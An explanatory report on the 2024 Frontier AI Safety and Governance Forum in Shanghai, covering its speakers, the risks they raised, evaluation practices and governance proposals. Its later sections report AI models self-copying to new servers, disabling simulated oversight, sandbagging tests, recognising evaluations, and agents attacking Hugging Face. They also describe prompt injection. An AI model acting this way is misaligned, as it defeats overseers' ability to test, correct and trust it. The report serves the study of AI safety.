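# The Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai

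## What was the forum, and who took part?

The Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum took place in Shanghai on 5 July 2024, during the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's flagship AI event. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing AI safety organisation, hosted the forum. Its 26 speakers came from China, North America, Europe and Singapore, most of them from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. They discussed the risks of frontier AI, how to test for them, and how governments should respond.

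According to Concordia AI's published summary, the programme had four themes: AI safety research, AI safety testing, AI safety guidance (in effect, national rules and policy) and international governance. Zhuang Mudi, a Shanghai official, gave the opening remarks. Each theme had talks by several speakers, followed by a moderated discussion with further experts. The last theme also had a fireside chat between the head of an American think tank and a Chinese policy scholar about the official dialogue on AI between their governments. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, closed the forum.

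### The World AI Conference in 2024

Shanghai hosted the first WAIC in 2018, according to China Daily. The conference is as much a trade fair as a meeting. In 2024, more than 500 companies exhibited, over 300,000 people had visited by the afternoon of 6 July, and participants signed 24 industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion), according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). Concordia AI's forum was one of 107 at the conference, a count given in the organisers' closing press release, Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024*.

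In 2024 the organisers raised the conference's political rank. They added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name, and nine ministries and agencies hosted it with the city, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, spoke at the opening ceremony on 4 July. No official that senior had attended before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference, and the conference also held its first meeting of ministers from many countries in 2024. It has kept its rank since then. Li returned in 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote in July 2026, his first appearance there in person, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

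Li spoke mainly about development in 2024. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) led with his offer to work with other countries so that AI serves global development and human well-being. He raised safety as a condition. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai*, his third proposal was that countries should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards to keep AI "safe, reliable, controllable". Chinese diplomacy also emphasised development that week. On 1 July the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, according to Xinmin's newspaper page *以善治促善智* (2024).

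At the same opening ceremony Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Akin describes it as a refinement of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had proposed in October 2023. Its first section deals with promoting AI development and its second with "Maintaining AI safety". In the official English text, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), the safety section contains these commitments:

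- rules on data protection and privacy, which come first and receive special emphasis;
- "reliable AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored and traced";
- encouragement for countries to test and assess AI according to its level of risk, and to review the ethics of research;
- stronger cybersecurity, and joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.

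The section also makes human decision-making and supervision the basis for using AI to prevent AI risks. It has no clause on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, although several speakers at the forum raised that danger the next day. The Declaration also doesn't name signatories, deadlines or a body to carry it out. It ends with an appeal to governments, scientists and companies for "positive responses", so it is useful as a statement of direction.

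That safety section is broad partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", the prevention of accidents and harm, and "security", protection against attack and against threats to the state. An English translator has to choose between them each time. The official version has "AI safety" in the heading and "data security" in the first sentence below it. In *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, Jin and Qian (2024) wrote that the Declaration was meant to ensure "AI safety". In the next sentence they reported the view of Lu Chuanying, a scholar at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, that it puts industrial development before "security", which Lu called rare among such initiatives. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore be thinking of leaked personal data, foreign hackers, or a system that escapes its operators, and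 readers can only tell which from the context.

### Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Concordia AI is a social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to his biography on the website of SCAI, a Singapore conference (*Brian TSE*, 2025). The organisation has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and Tse advises WAIC on AI governance, according to an undated event page, *AI Governance in Singapore*. Concordia AI publishes a newsletter and regular reports in English on AI safety in China.

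Concordia AI has its own position in the debate. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, Tse argued for international red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that an AI system must never have or show. According to Concordia AI's account of the summit, its staff member Kwan Yee Ng was in the writing group of the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, presented that report's findings at the Shanghai forum, where Ng moderated the final panel.

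AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as a key state-backed laboratory. It develops large models and studies their safety. At WAIC's closing ceremony, it signed agreements with nine organisations to improve its general-purpose model. Zhou Bowen, its director and chief scientist, also held a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Concordia AI lists itself as the host in its summary and names no co-organiser. The laboratory's reported role as co-organiser is unconfirmed. But four of the 26 speakers came from the laboratory, more than from any other institution, and one of them spoke last. The two organisations had already worked together in 2023, when they wrote a draft report on safety practices for frontier AI with two Tsinghua institutes. In 2025 they jointly published a framework for managing severe AI risks.

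### The speakers

The table follows the order of the themes. "Country" means the country of the speaker's institution, and Chinese names have the surname first.

| Name | Post in July 2024 | Country | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang Mudi | Deputy Secretary-General, Shanghai Municipal Government | China | Opening |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Canada | Research |
| Gao Wen | Director, Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | Research |
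| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | China | Research |
| Dawn Song | Professor, UC Berkeley | US | Research |
| Shao Jing | Head of large model safety team, Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Research |
| Yang Yaodong | Deputy Director, Center for AI Safety and Governance, Peking University | China | Research |
| Zhang Zhuosheng | Professor, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | China | Research |
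| Chris Meserole | Executive Director, Frontier Model Forum | US | Testing |
| Wei Kai | Director, AI Research Institute, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | China | Testing |
| Qiao Yu | Assistant Director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Testing |
| Xiong Deyi | Professor, Tianjin University | China | Testing |
| Ruimin He | Chief AI Officer, Singapore | Singapore | Testing, guidance |
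| Gaël Varoquaux | Researcher, Inria; France AI Commission | France | Guidance |
| Zhang Linghan | Professor, China University of Political Science and Law | China | Guidance |
| Mark Nitzberg | Executive Director, Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | US | Guidance |
| Ji Weidong | Professor, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | China | Guidance |
| Wang Yingchun | Deputy Director, Governance Research Center, Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Guidance |
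| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | US | International |
| Xue Lan | Director, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | China | International |
| Zeng Yi | Director, Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | International |
| Irene Solaiman | Head of Global Policy, Hugging Face | US | International |
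| Robert Trager | Co-Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | UK | International |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs | Executive Director, Global AI Risks Initiative, Centre for International Governance Innovation | Canada | International |
| Matt Sheehan | Fellow, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | US | International |
| Zhou Bowen | Director and Chief Scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Closing |

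Fifteen of the 26 speakers worked at Chinese institutions and six at American ones. Eleven came from universities and seven from public laboratories and research institutes. Four came from think tanks, if the term is used loosely enough to include CAICT, which is affiliated with the Chinese government. The other two think tanks, Carnegie and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, are independent. Three of the speakers (Zhang Linghan, Zeng Yi and Ruimin He) also sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

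The leading AI companies were largely missing. Nobody spoke for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Baidu, Tencent or Zhipu AI, although Shanghai Municipal Government's *Preparations for World AI Conference in final stages* (2024) lists products from the last three among the conference's exhibits. The only industry speakers came from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum, a body through which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other developers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, came as an academic. No serving official of the American, British or French government was on the list.

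Concordia AI also chose guests who were likely to take severe risks seriously. Six weeks earlier, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan had all signed "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article in *Science* (Tsinghua University, 2024). Agreement among such guests is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese scientists or officials think in general.

Zhuang Mudi, the only Chinese government official on the programme, spoke for Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, he referred to three documents: China's Global AI Governance Initiative, Shanghai's policy for promoting the AI industry, and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks that China signed alongside the United States, Britain and others at a summit in England in November 2023. He cited the Bletchley Declaration even though the Shanghai Declaration, issued the day before, does not mention it. Zhuang also said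 that Shanghai wanted a leading role in AI safety and governance. The city would support researchers and explore testing large models and setting up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Concordia AI's summary includes no dates or budgets for these plans.

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance held a separate WAIC forum on 4 July under a similar title, "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies: Governance Challenges and Response Measures". Xue Lan spoke at both, which makes them easy to confuse. The Tsinghua event had its own guests, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the rector of the United Nations University, according to SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024).

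### The forerunner in Hong Kong

Seven months earlier, on 9 December 2023, Concordia AI had chaired a smaller meeting, the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum, at a conference that Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised in Hong Kong. Concordia AI's account lists thirteen guests and two guiding questions: what scientists and developers could do for safety, and what governments could do together.

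Several participants came from AI developers. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic explained the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which its security standards become stricter as its models become more capable. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, spoke about the need to predict how models will progress and to understand how they work. Xie Xing of Microsoft Research Asia joined the first panel.

None of these companies sent a speaker to Shanghai. The guest list had doubled and gained mostly in institutional rank, with a city official, the heads of two major Chinese laboratories, a director at CAICT and the president of Carnegie. Zhou Bowen was the only guest on both lists. He had been a Tsinghua professor in December and was director of Shanghai AI Laboratory by July. Concordia AI gives no reason for the companies' absence. The setting may have played a part, since Hong Kong had offered a meeting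 place between China and the rest of the world, while WAIC was a Chinese state event. This is a guess, and scheduling could explain the absence equally well.

### What survives of the forum

The fullest written record is Concordia AI's English summary, which covers most speakers in two to five sentences. It is an organiser's account of its own event, and any "clear consensus" it describes on a panel is Concordia AI's judgement. Concordia AI also posted recordings of the speeches on its YouTube channel, though Meserole's had yet to be added when the summary appeared. The recordings are the best check on exact wording, especially where a Chinese speaker said *anquan*, which Concordia AI's staff had to translate as either "safety" or "security".

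## What dangers did the speakers describe, and how did they want to test for them?

The speakers in the research session agreed that nobody yet knew how to guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system, but they prioritized different dangers and proposed different remedies.

### The research talks

Yoshua Bengio chaired and presented the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Seventy-five experts contributed to it, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Among the people at the Shanghai forum, Dawn Song, Zhang Ya-Qin and Gaël Varoquaux had been senior advisers on the report, and Zeng Yi had sat on its advisory panel.

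The experts found that developers had various ways to reduce risk but none that gave strong assurances. Developers mostly assess a model by trying it on sample inputs, which can miss hazards because the model may behave differently for another user or in another situation. They can also train a model to withstand inputs that attackers design to make it fail, but attackers can usually find new ones with low to moderate effort. Even a model's developers understand little about how it produces an output. The experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 were not capable of causing a loss of control, but they disagreed about later systems.

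According to Concordia AI, Bengio called for international cooperation, risk thresholds, early-warning mechanisms, and investment in AI that is safe by design, meaning developers can show it is safe in advance instead of correcting faults after training. Thresholds and early warnings only work if someone can measure how dangerous a model is, which his own report had found hard to do. Safe design would reduce the need for such measurements, but in 2024 it was still being researched, and no developer could build a leading model that way.

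Gao Wen spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that would match or surpass people at almost all intellectual tasks. He divided its risks into three classes: technical problems within the systems, dangers from technological progress, and ethical problems, which can follow from proper use as well as misuse. A company that lawfully replaced half its staff with AI would arguably create an ethical problem without misusing the technology.

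Gao wanted several layers of prevention: making models easier to interpret, controlling their "value orientations", setting technical standards and working with other countries. Concordia AI doesn't say whose values he meant. This matters because a model can follow one company's or government's values and still endanger other people.

Zhang Ya-Qin was more explicit about catastrophe. He listed loss of control, misuse, problems with embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world, for example through robots) and existential risks from AGI, which are risks to humanity's survival. He proposed five measures:

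- tiered governance, which usually means stricter rules for riskier systems;
- methods for identifying AI-generated content;
- a tenth of AI research and development effort for "safety/security" (Concordia AI used both English words here, probably for *anquan*);
- clear red lines for the development and use of AI;
- stronger channels for international communication.

Most of these are useful for ordinary regulation as well as for catastrophic risk. Identifying AI-generated content helps against fraud and disinformation, but it would do little about a system that people can no longer stop, a danger the red lines address most directly.

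### Dawn Song on steering and proof

Dawn Song argued that existing methods of safety and alignment are fragile. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to defeat it, needn't be sophisticated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers have bypassed safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

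Song introduced recent progress in representation control and activation steering, two closely related techniques that change a model's behaviour from the inside. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A common form of steering works like this:

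1. Researchers write many pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question.
2. They run the texts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They subtract the average for the dishonest texts from the average for the honest ones. The result, *v*, is a direction that stands for honesty inside the model.
4. When the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at that layer, so that the next layer receives *h* + α*v* instead of *h*.

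The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model towards honesty and a negative one pushes it away, while a very large one tends to produce nonsense. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so researchers can switch it on and off. They can also use *v* as a detector by measuring how far the activations point in its direction.

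Steering is more direct than asking a model to be honest, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. If all the honest examples happened to be polite, *v* may partly stand for politeness. The technique also requires access to a model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

Song also recommended safe-by-design systems with provable guarantees. Engineers would state precisely what a system must never do, then prove mathematically that it can't do it. Programmers already do this for some software, for instance by proving that one program can't read another's memory. This is much harder for a language model. Nobody has defined "harmful advice" precisely enough for a proof, which would also need a reliable description of how people and computers respond to the model. Engineers may find it easier to prove things about the software around a model, such as which files the model can open.

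### The panel and the Beijing red lines

Song then joined Shao Jing, Yang Yaodong and Zhang Zhuosheng for a discussion, in which all four agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure the safety of models. They also discussed the complications posed by models that handle images as well as text, and by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser.

Each panellist stressed a different danger. Yang worried about systems that copy and improve themselves without human help. Song wanted early detection of agents that derive dangerous subgoals from the goals people give them. Seeking power is the standard example of such a subgoal, because money, access and computing power help with almost any goal. Zhang Zhuosheng said that agents acting in an open environment need active detection of harmful behaviour from within the model. Shao expected the risks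 to intensify in specialised fields such as scientific research.

Four months earlier, scientists had set five red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. The table lists the red lines from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) beside the panel's concerns.

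| Red line | What no AI system should do | Closest concern on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Yang: self-replication and self-improvement |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its power and influence | Song: dangerous subgoals |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Shao: use in science (partial match) |
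| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | None in Concordia AI's summary |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Zhang Zhuosheng: detection from within the model (partial match) |

Yang and Song had both signed the Beijing statement, which explains the two close matches. Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed it too, according to the list of signatories on the IDAIS website, but Shao, Zhang Zhuosheng and Gao Wen are not on the list. The panel therefore gives the red lines little independent support, but it does show that some of their Chinese signatories were willing to repeat these worries at a state-backed conference. The scientists had also presented the lines to senior Chinese officials in March. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's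 *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but that is the organisers' own account.

The Beijing statement makes developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If the Shanghai panel was right, no developer of a powerful model could have done this in July 2024. Guarantees and proofs didn't exist for such models, so developers had only tests to rely on.

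### Chris Meserole's five practices

Chris Meserole, who spoke for the developers' Frontier Model Forum, opened the testing session with four types of safety evaluation and five best practices. Later that month his organisation explained the same practices in writing, in Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*:

- **Account for prompt sensitivity.** Small changes in wording can change the result. A question about an explosive device and one about homemade fireworks may get different responses, so testers should ask for the same thing in many ways.
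- **Be careful about transparency.** Outsiders can only check a test if they know how it works, but published questions may end up in the training data of later models. The brief suggests publishing some questions and hiding the rest.
- **Test systems as well as models.** A chatbot usually consists of a model plus filters and other safeguards, and the combination behaves differently from the model alone.
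- **Test both normal and adversarial use.** Ordinary users may run into harms that no attacker was looking for, and attackers find failures that ordinary users never see.
- **Consider marginal risk.** This is the risk that an AI system adds to what people could already do without it, for example with a web search.

The brief adds a sixth practice, which is to involve experts on the danger in question, such as biologists for biological weapons.

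In an example of marginal risk with invented numbers, a tester asks 400 untrained volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure that is harmless but about as difficult as a dangerous one. Half of them may use only web search, and 30 of these 200 succeed (15%). The other 200 also have an AI system, and 44 of them succeed (22%). The system's marginal risk is the difference, 7 percentage points. With groups of this size the margin of error is almost 8 points, so the tester can't rule out that the system adds nothing. The tester then gives another 200 volunteers the same system without its safeguards, and 90 succeed (45%). Without safeguards, the marginal risk is 30 points, most of which the safeguards had prevented.

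A company can miss a growing danger if it compares each new model only with the last one. Suppose it releases a model whenever the success rate rises by less than 5 points. Five releases that add 4 points each would all pass, yet the rate would climb from 15% to 35%. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this. Comparison is also less relevant for some harms. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that whether a system is biased at all can matter more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

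### What Chinese institutions were testing

Wei Kai of CAICT said that understanding of what models can do had not kept up with their progress. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had its own AI Safety Benchmark, a set of test questions and a method for scoring the answers. Wei said the benchmark for the second quarter of 2024 covered societal ethics and red lines, or "bottom lines", in the development and use of AI.

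CAICT had published the first results with an industry alliance in April 2024. They covered topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to *Abandoned?*, a 2025 issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. A state-affiliated institute was therefore already testing for something close to the Beijing line on power seeking. But a question-and-answer test can only show what a model writes about power. An agent with access to a computer could collect passwords it doesn't need even if it had answered every question perfectly.

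The benchmark later became narrower. CAICT published results every quarter, and in late 2024 it tested seven language models and nine multimodal ones against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The first update of 2025 covered only hallucination, the invention of false information. ChinAI also found that CAICT didn't publicly say which companies received which scores, which makes the results less useful to customers and puts less pressure on companies that score badly. CAICT has since become somewhat more open. In November 2025 it published full results for the security of coding models for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

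Qiao Yu described sets of test cases that Shanghai AI Laboratory had built for models that handle both images and text, because these models raise alignment problems of their own. For example, a user might send a photograph of two cleaning products and ask, "Can I mix these?" The photograph and the question are each harmless, but a wrong answer could lead to someone being poisoned. An attacker can also put instructions into a picture, where a filter that checks only the typed text won't find them. Concordia AI reports no scores from these tests. Qiao also mentioned research on the alignment of several agents working together, and a standard for testing generative AI that the laboratory was helping to write in a group under the Cyber Security Association of China.

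New tests need maintenance, and the laboratory's record was mixed. It had released Flames, a Chinese-language test of models' values, with Fudan University in November 2023. When Ding checked in 2025, its code had not changed since December 2023 and its leaderboard still showed the original results.

### Outside testers and a shared vocabulary

Xiong Deyi and Ruimin He joined the three speakers for the panel on testing. According to Concordia AI, the participants clearly agreed that both existing harms and potential risks need testing. Xiong emphasised misalignment, catastrophic misuse and the further dangers of more autonomous systems. The participants also recognised that existing tests were insufficient and ad hoc, and Qiao asked for more rigorous methods.

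The speakers then discussed who should do the testing. Wei argued that third-party testers provide a public good, since shared tests can reduce what each company spends on safety. Wei had an interest in this view because his organisation, CAICT, is a third-party tester. Ruimin He said that Singapore gives companies an open-source toolkit, AI Verify, to test their own products. This approach is cheaper and spreads faster, but it lets companies choose which results to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' organisation, has since accepted part of Wei's case. It wrote in a technical report (2025) that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise "in appropriate contexts".

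Meserole called for a "shared vocabulary", so that terms such as "red-teaming" mean the same thing everywhere. Red-teaming usually means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, but it can refer to an afternoon of trick questions or to months of work by specialists, so two companies can both truthfully report red-teaming when they have done very different amounts of testing. Work on a vocabulary continued after the forum. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from over six countries to look for consensus on safety testing. The same month, the developers' organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, published its own classification of tests, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

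### Do these verdicts still hold in 2026?

The research panel's verdict on alignment still holds. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that computer scientists still could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid specific harmful behaviours. Safeguards against misuse had improved, making attacks harder, but attackers could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Concordia AI now runs its own tests of leading models and has found a similar split. A May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China* reads "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates".

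Some of the behavior the panel feared has since appeared in experiments. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what it had been told were its own parameters to new servers when it had the chance, which is the first step of the self-replication that worried Yang. Other models switched off simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". The report still concluded, as its 2024 version had, that current systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

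That judgement is less reassuring now. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose head of policy had spoken in Shanghai. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* discusses this attack alongside the institute's finding about its own cybersecurity tests. People could still stop the agents, so this was not a permanent loss of control, but the attack happened outside a laboratory simulation.

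Testing has become harder since the forum, mainly because models now often recognise a test. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, and it considered doing badly on purpose in order to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Even if a tester follows Meserole's practices of varying the wording, testing the whole system and choosing a sensible baseline, the model may still behave well only because it has detected the test. The Beijing scientists had anticipated this difficulty with their red line on deception, since a system that crosses it makes tests for the other four red lines unreliable.

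By July 2026 this was a mainstream concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says behaviour that undermines human control has become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". This research agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Four of the forum's speakers, Bengio, Song, Zhang Ya-Qin and Meserole, sat on its steering committee, so it partly reflects their views two years later.

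Activation steering, which Song presented as a way to control models, has since become a tool for testing them. If researchers can find the direction in a model's activations that stands for "this is a test", they can subtract it and see whether the model then behaves worse. According to Apollo Research (2026), evaluators used steering in alignment tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Apollo argues that outside testers now need this kind of access to a model's internals, and that without it governments may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about loss of control. Apollo is an outside tester and would benefit from such access. But its argument also applies to CAICT and the other independent testers Wei wanted to involve, because a tester who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether the model has recognised the test without saying so.

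## What rules and what international cooperation did they propose?

Test results protect people only if someone is required to act on them. The forum's other two themes covered who that should be, within countries and internationally.

Four speakers described how their own countries approach AI. As Singapore's Chief AI Officer, Ruimin He could speak for its government. Gaël Varoquaux, Mark Nitzberg and Zhang Linghan were researchers, so they gave informed opinions about France, the United States and China, respectively, rather than statements of official policy.

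### France and the case for openness

Varoquaux works at Inria, a French public research institute, and presented *Our Ambition for France*, the report of a government commission on AI. According to Concordia AI, he stressed that French AI involves many parties and that they are committed to open source, which means publishing software or models so that anyone can use and change them. He said France was trying to prevent misinformation, leaks of private data, bias, and the concentration of power in a few AI companies.

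Openness directly addresses the concentration of power, because a hospital that can run a free model doesn't depend on a single supplier. It does less to address bias and privacy, and it can make misinformation cheaper to produce. Varoquaux's four harms did not include loss of control, which Zhang Ya-Qin had raised in the research session.

In the international session, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued more broadly for openness, saying that transparency makes AI safer because outsiders can improve the datasets and review the science. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but her argument is sound for data and research methods. It is weaker for the parameters of the most capable models, because nobody can recall them once they are published, and users can train the safeguards away.

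China faces the same choice. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models because training costs so much that they need the revenue, and because the risks of release grow with the models' abilities. Xi nevertheless repeated China's commitment to open source in his July 2026 speech.

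### Singapore and the United States

Ruimin He advised policymakers to be humble and consult experts, reject false choices such as that between innovation and regulation, keep up with the technology, and cooperate on interoperable standards for safety testing. A developer could then test a model once and regulators in several countries would accept the result. Singapore has an interest in this, since few developers would repeat an expensive test for such a small market. Wei Kai's institute, CAICT, took up a similar idea in July 2026, when it launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

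Nitzberg said that the United States wanted its AI industry to grow while protecting the public and the economy. He also argued against common misperceptions about how regulation relates to innovation, how capability relates to safety, and how red lines differ from a pause in AI development. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission leaves a company free to build a better translator, while a pause would stop that work too. But a red line can have an effect similar to a pause if developers must first show that their models won't cross it, as the Beijing scientists wanted, because they may have to wait until somebody finds a way to show this.

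Nitzberg's description of American institutions is now out of date. He told the panel that the US AI Safety Institute, with which his Berkeley centre cooperated, was a central body for tracking and measuring adverse events. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The renamed centre still tests models before release and has agreements with five developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But in June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to new models that gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. Tanner and colleagues point out that the centre's parent agency got only a consultative role.

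### Zhang Linghan's case against risk levels

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, criticised risk-based regulation, the best-known way of writing AI rules. Regulators using this approach sort AI systems into risk levels in advance and put stricter duties on the higher ones. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force the following month, bans a few uses outright, sets heavy duties for uses such as screening job applicants, requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines, and leaves most other software alone.

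Zhang said that this approach has limitations and that China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead. She proposed separating immediate risks from uncertain future ones and weighing short-term and long-term needs, including safe development, services and infrastructure. She tied the strategy to China's official goal of a "community of shared future for humankind".

Concordia AI gives only this outline, but the reasoning is probably as follows. To put a system on a level, a regulator must estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A regulator can do this for a hiring tool with a record of errors but must mostly guess for a model that might help someone design a weapon in three years, yet both systems get the same kind of label. General-purpose models are also hard to place, because one customer may use a model for poems and another for medical advice. And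 a scale of risks leaves out what a country loses by not building a system. That loss matters a lot to Zhang, who told the panel that China is a "leading follower" whose rules must help the technology develop while making clear who is legally responsible for it.

Other speakers had asked for the kind of dividing lines that Zhang distrusted. Bengio wanted risk thresholds, and Zhang Ya-Qin wanted tiers. Her objection is strongest against levels that depend on how people will use a system. A threshold can instead be based on something testers have measured in the model, such as its marginal risk, regardless of the customer's purpose. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the testing panel had agreed that existing measurements were inadequate.

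Zhang's alternative, a "value-based" strategy, has a more serious gap because it doesn't specify when a developer should stop. Two people with the same values can disagree about whether to release a model, and a threshold would settle that disagreement.

Chinese policy is also more open to levels than Zhang's contrast suggests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already called for supervision by category and grade. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed shared categories and grades of AI risk first among the likely topics for talks with the United States in November 2026. Europe's experience partly supports Zhang. In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the delay mainly shows that the duties are hard to put into practice.

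### China's national AI law

Zhang said that China's forthcoming national AI law should be a "calling card" for explaining the Chinese model to the rest of the world. She was one of the scholars who published a proposed text for the law in March 2024.

China still had no unified national law on AI as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also promised separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards covering the whole life of a system. In March, the justice minister said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation during the year. Caixin's report gives no date for a draft, and scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposal in October.

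In the meantime China relies on narrower rules, such as those for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, wrote that China emphasises the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. This approach suits harms such as fraud, which happen when somebody uses a product, better than loss of control, because a dangerous model could cause trouble inside the developer's own computers before it becomes a product. In his speech, Xi called for new AI laws, monitoring of technical risks and emergency response. Schaefer now expects tighter rules and more testing of models' capabilities before release.

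### How much to spend on safety

Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported spending a third of AI research and development funds on "safety and assurance", more than the tenth that Zhang Ya-Qin proposed.

The gap is odd because Zhang Ya-Qin had endorsed both figures. The *Science* article he signed in May 2024 asked companies and public funders for at least a third. He may have thought 10% more realistic for a Chinese audience, but Concordia AI doesn't report his reasons. The two figures may also count different things. A company that includes content moderation in its safety budget can reach 10% without any research on loss of control.

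Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory offered the panel a different kind of rule, the "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at roughly the same rate. The rule concerns progress rather than spending, so it would call for half the budget to go to safety only if the same amount of money produced about as much progress in safety as in capability.

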